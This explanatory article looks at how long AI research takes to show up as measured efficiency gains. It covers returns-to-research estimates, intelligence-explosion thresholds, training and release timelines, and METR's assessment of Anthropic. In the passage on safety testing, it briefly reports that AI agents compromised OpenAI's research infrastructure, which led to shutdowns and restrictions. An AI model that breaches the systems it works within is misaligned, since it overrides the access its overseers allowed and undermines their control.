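# Time lags between AI research effort and measured efficiency gains

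## Research effort, efficiency and the returns between them

Time lags in AI research are the delays between doing work on AI software and seeing its results in measurements of AI progress. That progress comes partly from compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, and partly from software, meaning the algorithms, code and training data that determine how much a given amount of compute achieves. Economists and AI forecasters try to estimate how much software improvement a given amount of research produces. They want this estimate mainly because AI systems do a growing share of AI research, and the estimate bears on whether progress would speed up or gradually stop if AI systems did all of it. To make the estimate, they must decide, often implicitly, which year's research to match with which year's improvement.

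### Software efficiency

Software efficiency describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Suppose the best model of one year takes 100 units of compute to train and scores 70% on a test. If developers reach 70% a year later with 50 units on the same chips, software efficiency has doubled. Only ratios matter, so analysts usually set some starting year to 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025) set 2024 to 1 in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for the research group Epoch AI. If models of 2025 need about a third of the training compute for the same performance, software efficiency in 2025 is 3. This treats all the software of a given year as equally good, an assumption Ho and Whitfill call dubious.

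These examples concern training. Developers also use compute for inference (running a finished model), where efficiency can improve at a different pace.

Nobody observes software efficiency directly, though computer chess comes close. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) follows the open-source chess engine Stockfish from 2013 to 2024. Stockfish's developers estimate how many rating points each update adds, and an analyst can convert those points into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain. For machine learning, the paper describes two cruder methods. Analysts may pick a benchmark and a passing score, then track how the resources needed to reach that score fall over time. Or they may fit a statistical model that predicts performance from resources and use it to calculate an average rate of improvement. Both methods produce a single number,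 even though an innovation can save far more compute in a large training run than in a small one. Both also rely on scores from finished models, so they miss ideas that have so far worked only in a laboratory's internal experiments.

### Research effort

Research effort is the labour and experiment compute used to improve AI software in a given period. Labour is the time of researchers and engineers and, increasingly, the work of AI systems. Experiment compute is used to test ideas rather than to train the final model. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat effective effort as a function of both, with one parameter for how easily labour can replace compute. If labour replaces compute poorly, a laboratory that doubles its staff without adding chips has much less than twice the effective effort.

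Ho and Whitfill combine compute and staff into a measure of OpenAI's research effort between 2022 and 2025. They estimate that compute grew at a rate of 1.3 a year and staff at 0.85. These rates are continuously compounded, so 0.69 a year means doubling every year. They give compute a weight of about two thirds, based on its share of OpenAI's research spending. The weighted average is about 1.15, which means effort roughly tripled each year.

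Such figures exist for few companies and few years, so analysts often count papers or authors instead. It is hard to decide which work to include. A count of language papers leaves out the computer vision research that contributed much to residual connections, a component of most language models. Counting one laboratory's staff leaves out the academics whose ideas it borrows. Ho and Whitfill suspect that a wider count would show effort growing more slowly, which would make the same efficiency gains look like a better return.

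### The idea production function

An idea production function is an equation that links the growth of efficiency to research effort and to the efficiency already reached. The economist Charles Jones introduced the usual form in 1995 to describe the productivity of whole economies:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is software efficiency, and dA/dt is its rate of change. Dividing dA/dt by A gives the proportional growth rate, such as 50% a year. I is research effort. The constant θ (theta) sets the scale, and its value depends on the units chosen.

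The exponent λ (lambda) determines how strongly growth responds to effort at a given moment. Doubling effort doubles the growth rate if λ = 1, but raises it by only about 41% if λ = 0.5. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the economists' phrase "stepping on toes" for this shortfall, which arises because people who work at the same time duplicate one another's work and need coordinating.

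The exponent β (beta) governs how much harder improvement becomes as efficiency rises, which Ord calls "fishing out". With β = 1, a doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same effort can produce. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples of discoveries that researchers have already made and cannot make again: removing duplicate text from web data, and balancing the size of a model against the amount of data it trains on.

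The returns to research are the ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β. r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. This interpretation is exact when effort and efficiency both grow at constant rates, a condition that also makes r easy to estimate.

Call the two constant growth rates g_A for efficiency and g_I for effort. The left side of the equation is g_A, which does not change, so the right side cannot change either. But the right side has two moving parts. The term A^(−β) shrinks at the rate β × g_A, because rising efficiency makes further gains harder, while I^λ grows at the rate λ × g_I. The product stays constant only if these cancel:

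λ × g_I = β × g_A, and therefore r = λ/β = g_A / g_I

The returns to research, r, equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles twice a year while effort doubles once, r is 2. Tadepalli uses growth rates of 0.92 a year for efficiency and 0.86 for research labour, which gives an r of 1.07.

The shortcut of dividing growth rates is attractive because it needs little data. Estimating θ, λ and β separately requires efficiency figures for at least four dates, and more if the figures are noisy. For most kinds of software, the literature contains only a single average growth rate. Erdil and colleagues call the shortcut the "naive method" and recommend it for rough estimates. When growth isn't perfectly steady, it still works tolerably if effort keeps rising and λ is large, but it can mislead when λ is small.

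### Why r = 1 matters

Suppose that AI systems do all the research and the stock of compute stays fixed. Better software then lets the same chips run more automated researchers, so effort becomes proportional to efficiency: I = c × A, where c is a constant that reflects the stock of compute. Putting this into the equation gives

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ × c^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, each gain in efficiency raises the growth rate and the next gain comes sooner. If r is below 1, each gain lowers the growth rate, and if r is exactly 1, the growth rate holds steady. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls the first two outcomes "foom" and "fizzle", names it borrows from the forecaster Ajeya Cotra.

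*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) works through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. After about 17 months, software is improving ten times as fast as at the start. If the difference were −0.39, the doublings would instead slow down, taking 4.5, 5.9 and 7.7 months. The exponents deserve little trust. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. They hope their estimates of the ratio of λ to β are more reliable than their estimates of either exponent.

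The threshold also depends on labour being the only input to research. If experiments matter too, and compute for them is fixed, extra automated researchers add less. With compute weighted at two thirds, Ho and Whitfill multiply r by one third before comparing it with 1, so r would have to exceed 3. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects that the equation puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, although some experiments cannot begin until others have finished. On his account, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as software nears physical and computational limits, so the acceleration could not last forever.

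(A warning about notation: Ord uses r for 1 + λ − β. His r also crosses 1 where λ equals β, but other values do not match. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the ratio is 2 and Ord's r is 1.25.)

Estimates of r are close enough to 1 for modest errors to matter. For Stockfish, where the data are best, Epoch AI reports 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 has a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. A timing error that changed either estimate by a quarter could move it to the other side of 1.

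### Where time enters

In the idea production function, research effort immediately raises the growth rate of efficiency. Real research takes longer, and the lag is the time between the effort and the measured gain it causes.

The usual calculation of returns to research effort is a same-period estimate, which divides efficiency growth in a period by the growth of effort in that same period and so assumes a lag of zero. The actual lag could be longer than a year. For example, a team might start work on a new training method in March 2025 and find by September, through small experiments, that it saves compute. The company might then use the method in its next large training run, starting in January 2026. Training alone can take three months or more, as Chan and colleagues point out, so the company might release the model in June and outside testers might score it in July, sixteen months after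 the work began. The salaries and experiments would count as effort in 2025, but a same-period estimate would compare the efficiency gain with the growth of effort in 2026, when the team had moved on to methods for a later model.

Staff numbers at the leading laboratories have climbed steeply since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so the ratio depends a good deal on which years of research effort an analyst pairs with which years of efficiency gains. The choice would make no difference if effort had grown at a constant rate for many years.

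The periods over which research effort and efficiency are measured often do not match even roughly. Tadepalli acknowledges this problem in his own ratio. He measures the growth of research labour mostly since late 2022, and the growth of inference efficiency from April 2024 to November 2025. The later start is due to the available data and is not a deliberate allowance for delay. His figure of 0.92 also pools that inference estimate with three others, two of which cover 2012 to 2023. Much of the progress in the numerator therefore came before the hiring in the denominator, so the hiring cannot have caused it.

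Agricultural economists have dealt with this problem for decades. *Research Lags Revisited* (Alston, Pardey and Ruttan, 2008) divides the delay into a "gestation" or "invention" lag, before research has any effect, and an "adoption" lag, during which the effect grows as farmers take up the innovation. For AI, the gestation lag runs from the start of research until its result is usable, which in the example is March to September 2025. The adoption lag runs from then until the result is used in a product or a frontier training run (one at the largest current scale), which is September 2025 to January 2026. Training, release and scoring add another six months before anyone outside the company can see the gain.

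Shortening the gestation lag does not necessarily shorten the adoption lag. More researchers, or faster automated ones, might bring the September result forward to June. If the next large run still began in January, the gestation lag would fall by three months but the adoption lag would grow by the same amount, so the measured gain would arrive on the same day.

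## How an idea becomes a measured gain, and how long each stage takes

The sixteen-month delay in the last example was hypothetical. Real delays are hard to establish because developers announce the day they release a model but say little about the months before it. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how AI agents are changing the company's own research, sets out the order of events. Researchers design an improvement, write evaluations for it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, look for bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and put the ideas that work into a core training run. The company then trains the model further, tests its safety and releases it, after which outsiders score it.

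### Code and small experiments

An idea has no effect until someone turns it into code that changes how a model trains. The delay at this stage is mostly the time spent doing that work. OpenAI estimates how often its agents complete tasks that would take a person two to four hours, or four to eight. But one idea can require many such tasks, and OpenAI doesn't say how long the whole stage takes.

Researchers then try the code on small models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues did this for a range of well-known improvements to language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They changed one component at a time and measured how much compute the model needed to reach a fixed score. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as an older design, rather than the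 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate results. A laboratory therefore has to test improvements in combination, which takes more experiments and more chips.

This stage produces an estimate of how much compute a change would save. How long that takes is not public. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but it doesn't report how long experiments last or how many fail. It names compute as a limit on progress, so researchers presumably spend some of that time waiting for chips.

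### Tests at larger scale

A saving in a small model may shrink or vanish in a large one, so developers repeat promising experiments at increasing sizes. Muon is an unusually easy example to follow because much of the work was public. It is an optimizer, the rule for adjusting a model's internal numbers, or weights, during training. Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced it in October 2024, in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and wrote it up that December. In February 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported, in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, that the method needed two fixes to work well in larger models. With these, it matched the standard optimizer using about half the compute. When Moonshot scaled up again for Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, some internal values grew out of control, and the company had to add another correction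 before releasing the model in July 2025. The tests at intermediate size appeared four months after Muon was introduced, and the large model five months after that.

Small tests can also mislead researchers for much longer. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, published a rule for dividing a compute budget between a bigger model and more training data. In March 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that the rule gave too little to data and proposed an alternative, known as Chinchilla after their model. Gundlach and colleagues note that later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the original models. The two rules perform about equally well at the scales Kaplan's team tested and diverge only at larger ones. The correction took 26 months, and small experiments alone would probably not have produced it.

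### Waiting for the next large run

Developers settle a model's design before they commit thousands of chips to training it, so an idea that arrives after training starts usually has to wait for the next run. If usable ideas arrive evenly over time, the average wait is half the interval between runs, or three months for a company that starts a large run every six months.

The Chinchilla paper, from Google's sister company DeepMind, came too late to shape PaLM, which Google published a week later, in April 2022. PaLM had 540 billion weights and was trained on 780 billion tokens (words or word fragments), whereas Chinchilla's rule called for roughly 11 trillion for a model of that size. Google shifted the balance towards data in PaLM 2, which it released in May 2023.

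The wait may have been longer still at OpenAI. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, some seven times faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although they are almost three years apart.

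In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) argues that the sudden improvement comes largely from older research that was late to reach a model. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding ordinary improvements. All of these went into a model code-named Spud in about March 2026, and a few larger runs followed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, lends this some support. He described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition, and The Decoder reports that he called GPT-5.5 the result of a two-year research effort. If researchers found the improvements at an even rate over those two years, the average delay was about a year, with individual delays ranging from almost nothing to two years.

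The other explanation is that research became faster in 2026 as AI agents took on more of it. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers credited Codex, the company's coding agent, with helping to generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, whereas they credited people with the ideas behind the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Both explanations could be partly right, and the loss figures alone are not enough to tell them apart. Part of the pattern might also be an artefact. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects this, though Mowshowitz doubts it, and that OpenAI concedes its test set is small. Still, gw's account relies only on widely reported events, and any claim that research sped up in early 2026 has to address it first.

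### The training run

The length of the run itself is better documented, at least for developers who publish their methods. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported pretraining DeepSeek-V3 in under two months in 2024, on 2,048 chips. Meta used about 16,000 chips for the largest Llama 3 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one 54-day stretch of pretraining with 466 interruptions, most of them unplanned, but the chips spent more than 90% of that time on useful training. For the largest runs at closed laboratories, gw cites outside estimates of three to four months.

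*The Longest Training Run* (Sevilla et al., 2022) explains why training runs do not grow much longer than this. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a developer that starts later can overtake one that started earlier with worse tools. The paper calculates that a run of more than about 15 months would rarely make sense. Faster algorithmic progress lowers that limit because designs go out of date sooner.

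### From a trained model to a public score

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned good grades. Ideas for this stage can avoid the wait described above, because a developer can apply them to a model it already has. According to The Decoder, OpenAI built o1, o3 and o4-mini on GPT-4o. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, a month after the base model it was built on. Mowshowitz attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 to this later training and to the shift to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. During those years, an OpenAI researcher might have waited two years to see a result from work on pretraining,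 but only a few months for one from work on reinforcement learning.

Safety testing can take as long as pretraining, or longer. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after the model finished training. The same stage was apparently much shorter for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI was running reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models in July 2026. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) guesses that employees gained access late that month, because OpenAI's spending on agents per researcher rose steeply then. OpenAI had released the model by early September, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page lists a score for it dated 16 September. If Willison is right, OpenAI's researchers could use the model for about seven weeks before it had an independent score.

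Those weeks included two interruptions. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities led to further restrictions. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the workloads OpenAI analysed, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the decline. Measures like these can delay gains from one model while bringing forward research on another.

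### Five innovations and their dates

Publication dates give a rough check on how long ideas take to spread. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani and colleagues at Google, June 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. OpenAI's first GPT model used it a year later. In translation there was no gap, since the paper itself reported record results.

Mixture-of-experts layers took far longer. Such a layer contains many sub-networks and runs only a few for each token, which saves compute. Shazeer and colleagues described the modern version in January 2017. Google's GLaM, a research model comparable to GPT-3, used it in December 2021, and Google confirmed in February 2024 that its commercial model Gemini 1.5 Pro did too. Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, blamed the slow uptake on complexity, communication overhead between chips,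 and unstable training.

Rotary position embeddings, a way to represent the order of words, spread faster. Su and colleagues published the method in April 2021, volunteers at the open research group EleutherAI adopted it within weeks, and PaLM included it a year later. The method replaces one small component and requires no new infrastructure, which probably helped.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning reached users before its details were published, the reverse of the usual order. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and said it had trained the model this way, but did not publish the method. The first detailed public account of a comparable system came four months later, with DeepSeek-R1.

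| Innovation | First publication | First known use at or near the frontier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts layers | January 2017 | December 2021 (GLaM); February 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 59 months; 85 months |
| Transformer | June 2017 | June 2018 (GPT) | 12 months |
| Rotary position embeddings | April 2021 | April 2022 (PaLM) | 12 months |
| Muon | October 2024 | July 2025 (Kimi K2) | 9 months |
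| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | January 2025 (DeepSeek-R1) | September 2024 (o1) | −4 months |

An average of the last column would be misleading, because all five ideas succeeded and the list leaves out any that are still waiting for adoption. The gaps also omit the months or years of research before publication. "Frontier" is a loose term here, since Kimi K2 was among the best open models of its time, but its developer used much less compute than the largest American companies did.

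### Why publication is a poor marker

The gaps in the table appear to shrink over time. Ideas may be spreading faster, but growing secrecy would produce the same pattern. OpenAI and others outside Google could build on the transformer only after Google published it in 2017. By March 2023 OpenAI was withholding GPT-4's size, architecture and training method, citing competition as one reason. When companies start using ideas before they publish them, if they publish at all, the gap between publication and use shrinks and can turn negative, even if the time from research to use has not changed.

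Secrecy also hides when ideas were adopted. Press reports have long described GPT-4 as a mixture-of-experts model, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. If the reports are right, the first commercial use came in March 2023, and the longest gap in the table falls from 85 months to 74. A closed laboratory may also have used Muon, or something like it, before Moonshot did.

Laboratories rarely share even aggregate figures, as Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, remarks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pachocki acknowledged that releasing OpenAI's loss figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Kaplan responded in December with Anthropic's curve. The curves show when models improved, but not which ideas were responsible or when researchers had them.

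### Gains that grow with training scale

Some ideas save a larger share of compute in larger training runs, so they keep producing measured gains for years after adoption as runs grow.

Gundlach and colleagues describe this with a function f(C). If the old method uses compute C to reach some level of performance, the new method reaches it with C/f(C). For many improvements f is a constant, such as 1.5. But suppose that the loss, less a floor that no model can get below, is a × C^(−α) under the old method and b × C^(−α′) under the new one, where α′ is larger than α. The new method then improves faster as compute rises. Setting its loss at C/f equal to the old method's loss at C gives

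f(C) = (a/b)^(1/α′) × C^(1 − α/α′)

The exponent on C is positive, so the saving grows with the size of the run. If α is 80% of α′, a hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the saving by 100^0.2, or about 2.5, without any new discovery.

Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, the leading language architecture before 2017, at a range of small sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend, they estimate that the advantage was 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and 352-fold at 2023 levels. The 2023 estimate assumes that developers still split their compute according to Kaplan's old rule, so the two are not strictly comparable. Taken at face value, they imply that the advantage of the transformer, a 2017 idea, grew more than fourfold in six years simply because training runs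 got larger.

The move to the Chinchilla rule multiplies efficiency by 3.7 at 2023 scale, and all the improvements that do not depend on scale together multiply it by 2.6. With the transformer's gain included, the total is a factor of about 3,360. Because gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the transformer and the Chinchilla rule make up 88% of the gain they can account for by 2023. A good part of that gain arrived well after researchers had done the work.

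*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a stylised extreme case. Let A be the quality of algorithms, T the training compute and C the resulting capability. In the conventional model, C = A × T, a better algorithm raises capability immediately. In the alternative, C = min(A, T) × T, raising A above T has no effect until compute catches up. Suppose T is 20 and researchers raise A from 10 to 100. Capability only doubles, from 200 to 400. The new algorithms deliver their full tenfold gain over the old ones only when T reaches 100. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grows 4.1-fold a year, and at that rate the fivefold increase in T takes almost 14 months. This delay is added to those of the stages described so far, and better research management would not shorten it.

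Such ideas are also hard to recognise at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an innovation with large benefits at the frontier may look modest or even harmful in a small test. Researchers may then discard it, or return to it only when they can afford a larger experiment.

The evidence for all this is suggestive but thin. Gundlach and colleagues' largest transformer had 29 million weights, tiny by modern standards, and they extrapolate across several orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) looked for changing exponents in data on published models and concluded that the effect was negligible. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because compute rose over time in those data, so the effects of compute and calendar time are hard to separate statistically. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) reports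 that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent ideas cannot easily explain. It attributes more of the improvement to better training data, which can help without bigger training runs. Researchers may also have found ideas that suit large scales because their budgets were growing, in which case they might look for other kinds of ideas if compute stopped growing.

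The choice of baseline also changes the apparent lag. Suppose developers train a series of ever larger transformers with mixture-of-experts layers. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the models' efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, while their efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer stays at a constant factor of two. An analyst using the ordinary transformer as the baseline would conclude that the full benefit of these layers arrived as soon as they were adopted, whereas one using the LSTM would see efficiency still rising years later.

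### The gap between open and closed models

Another way to estimate how fast ideas spread is to measure how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. Among reasoning models, for example, DeepSeek's open-weight R1 came four months after the preview of o1. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek seemed to catch up while using less training compute.

A four-month gap between a closed model's release and an open model that matches it is better evidence about competition between companies than about how long research takes to produce gains. An open developer can train its model on a closed model's answers, a technique called distillation, and match many of its scores without learning how it was built. The developer may also have had the same idea independently, or have tuned its model to the benchmarks. All of these make the gap shorter than the time methods take to spread.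 Scarce compute makes it longer, because a developer may know exactly what a competitor did and still lack the chips to do it. If gains grow with scale, a developer with less compute would also get less from the same idea. The comparison also starts at the closed model's release, by which time its developer may have been using it for weeks or months.

### Stages that AI agents shorten

OpenAI gave its most detailed figures on automation in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better agents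 may not explain the whole increase.

Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. An agent that monitors a run spares researchers a tedious job and may save days by catching a fault early, but the run still takes weeks of computation. Serving code comes near the end of the process, so a delay there holds up the whole model.

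The clearest savings are in writing code and setting up experiments. Epoch AI found that contributors to Codex completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post from the first half of 2026, estimates that AI was by then making research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast. The hypothetical project at the end of the last section took six months of research and ten months of waiting, training, release and scoring. Even if the speed-up applied to all of the research, those six months would shrink to 3.75, and the total delay would fall from sixteen months to just under fourteen, provided the next large run also started earlier.

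Agents have improved since that estimate, and could eventually take over more of the choice of experiments and the analysis of results. For now, OpenAI's researchers complain about the agents' judgement, and very little of what agents produce is high-level planning. If agents' faster coding yields twice as many promising changes, a laboratory needs more compute to test them at larger scale, or has to leave more of them untested. The changes that pass still enter the same training run, so each new model may bring a larger gain without arriving any sooner. To release models sooner, the laboratory would have to start large runs more often, train on more chips, or spend less time on safety tests.

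## Which date the data record

A model reaches several milestones on its way to the public, and most datasets record only one of them. An analyst who plots progress against time has to choose which one to use. This choice, the dating rule, is different from a real delay. If a company finishes a model in March and releases it in September, users wait six months, which is a real delay. If one analyst plots that model in March and another in September, their graphs show progress at different times even though they agree about what happened.

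Dating models by release rather than completion shifts the whole progress curve later if the gap between the two dates is constant, but it also changes the slope if the gap varies. Suppose a laboratory's models improve steadily, and over one year it cuts the gap from six months to two. The models it releases that year cover sixteen months of internal progress, so a graph by release date shows progress a third faster than it was. If the laboratory became more cautious and lengthened the gap, progress would seem to slow.

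### Dates for models

The publication date of a paper is closest to the discovery, at least when researchers publish promptly. Cunningham and Rush (2026), in *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, used public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to look for an effect of language models. These records can include a discovery before it is used in a large training run, but they leave out whatever companies don't disclose.

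The date training ends would suit a study of research and efficiency better, because by then the developer has put in every idea the model will contain. But companies seldom announce that date, and it can be ambiguous because a developer may produce several versions from one pretrained model over several months. The date employees get access is easier to define. It is also the natural choice for studying whether AI speeds up AI research, because from then on employees can use the model to help build the next one.

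Outsiders usually know only a model's release date, which depends on safety testing and commercial timing as well as on research. They may run their benchmarks much later. For example, METR's time-horizon series, which tracks the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time, lists GPT-2 under February 2019, when OpenAI released it. METR tested the model years later, so a graph by test date would make it look recent.

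The other widely used public series is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so a model doesn't need to have taken every test. In September 2026 Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra 166, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) links to a graph of these scores by release date.

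Some measures have a date built into their definition. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the progress between two models as the factor of extra compute that would have brought the earlier one up to the level of the later one. It assumes that developers could use only the algorithms available when the earlier model was developed, with about three months to adapt them to the larger scale. If they could use the algorithms available at the earlier model's release, they would also have any improvements found between its development and release, and the measured progress would be smaller.

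### Dates for research effort

Year-end headcounts and annual averages can date the same hiring differently. Suppose a laboratory employs 400 researchers throughout 2023, hires at an even pace during 2024 until it has 800, and then stops. Year-end headcounts show staff doubling in 2024 and not growing in 2025. Annual averages are 400, 600 and 800, so they show growth of 50% in 2024 and 33% in 2025. The average is the better measure of work done, since someone who joins in December contributes almost nothing that year. If new staff also need six months to become productive, that is a real delay, and averaging does not remove it.

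Under steady growth, year-end and year-average headcounts give the same growth rate, but only if the analyst uses the same measure throughout. Ho and Whitfill estimated that OpenAI's staff grew at a rate of 0.85 a year. At that rate, the year-end headcount is about 48% above the year's average. An analyst who used an average for one year and a year-end figure for the next would conclude that staff had grown 3.5-fold, when they had grown 2.3-fold. This mistake is easy to make when the figures come from scattered press reports.

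Spending is harder to date. A company may pay for chips as soon as it buys them, so cash payments date the effort too early. Its accountants, however, spread the expense over the years in which the company expects to use the chips. Salaries are paid closer to the time of the work.

Companies can also buy compute well before they use it for research. If a company buys chips in January and switches them on in July, a count of purchases dates the effort six months too early. Once the chips are running, the company may use them to serve customers or for a final training run rather than for experiments. The best measure would be a log of the compute used for experiments each month, which companies rarely publish. An analyst who dates effort by chip purchases and efficiency gains by model releases overstates the lag, because the first date is too early and the second is too late.

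### A model finished in March and released in September

Suppose a laboratory develops a model's new methods at an even pace during 2025, finishes training the model at the end of March 2026, and releases it at the end of September. Training ends nine months after the midpoint of the research, and the release comes six months later. The model is twice as efficient as the laboratory's previous model, which it released a year earlier.

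An analyst plots the model by release date, in 2026, and compares the efficiency gain with average staff for that year. The laboratory averaged 200 researchers in 2024, 300 in 2025 and 600 in 2026. Efficiency and staff both doubled in 2026, so the same-period estimate of r is 1. But nine of the twelve months in that staff average came after training ended, and the researchers who joined in the last three months arrived after the release. Most of the work took place in 2025. If the analyst uses staff growth for that year instead, r is ln 2 / ln 1.5, or about 1.7.

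With annual data, correcting a date by a few months either has no effect or moves the gain by a full year. Plotting the model in March would not change the estimate, because March is also in 2026. If the laboratory had finished the model in December 2025 and released it in June 2026, the same six-month correction would have moved the gain into 2025 and changed the estimate from 1 to 1.7.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

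In 2026 METR had a rare chance to study Anthropic's models by the date employees got them. Anthropic had invited the group in (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026), and METR published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, but did not try out the unreleased models.

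Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR dated models Anthropic never released by the day most employees gained access, which places them on the same timeline as publicly known models. But the same rule has to apply to both groups. If an analyst dated released models by release and unreleased ones by staff access, the newest models would appear too early on the timeline. Spreading a year's gain over 11 months instead of 12 would raise the slope by about 9%.

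METR measured capability with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of explanatory notes, describes an index of roughly 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models have results on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ones. To detect an acceleration, analysts fit one line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it. The speed-up is the ratio of the two slopes.

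METR estimates that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The data are therefore compatible with almost no acceleration, although METR also had evidence that it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that progress was about twice as fast, but said a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

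The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the lower figure may be the misleading one. Dates could also explain some of the difference, since METR presumably had to use public release dates for most of the other companies' models.

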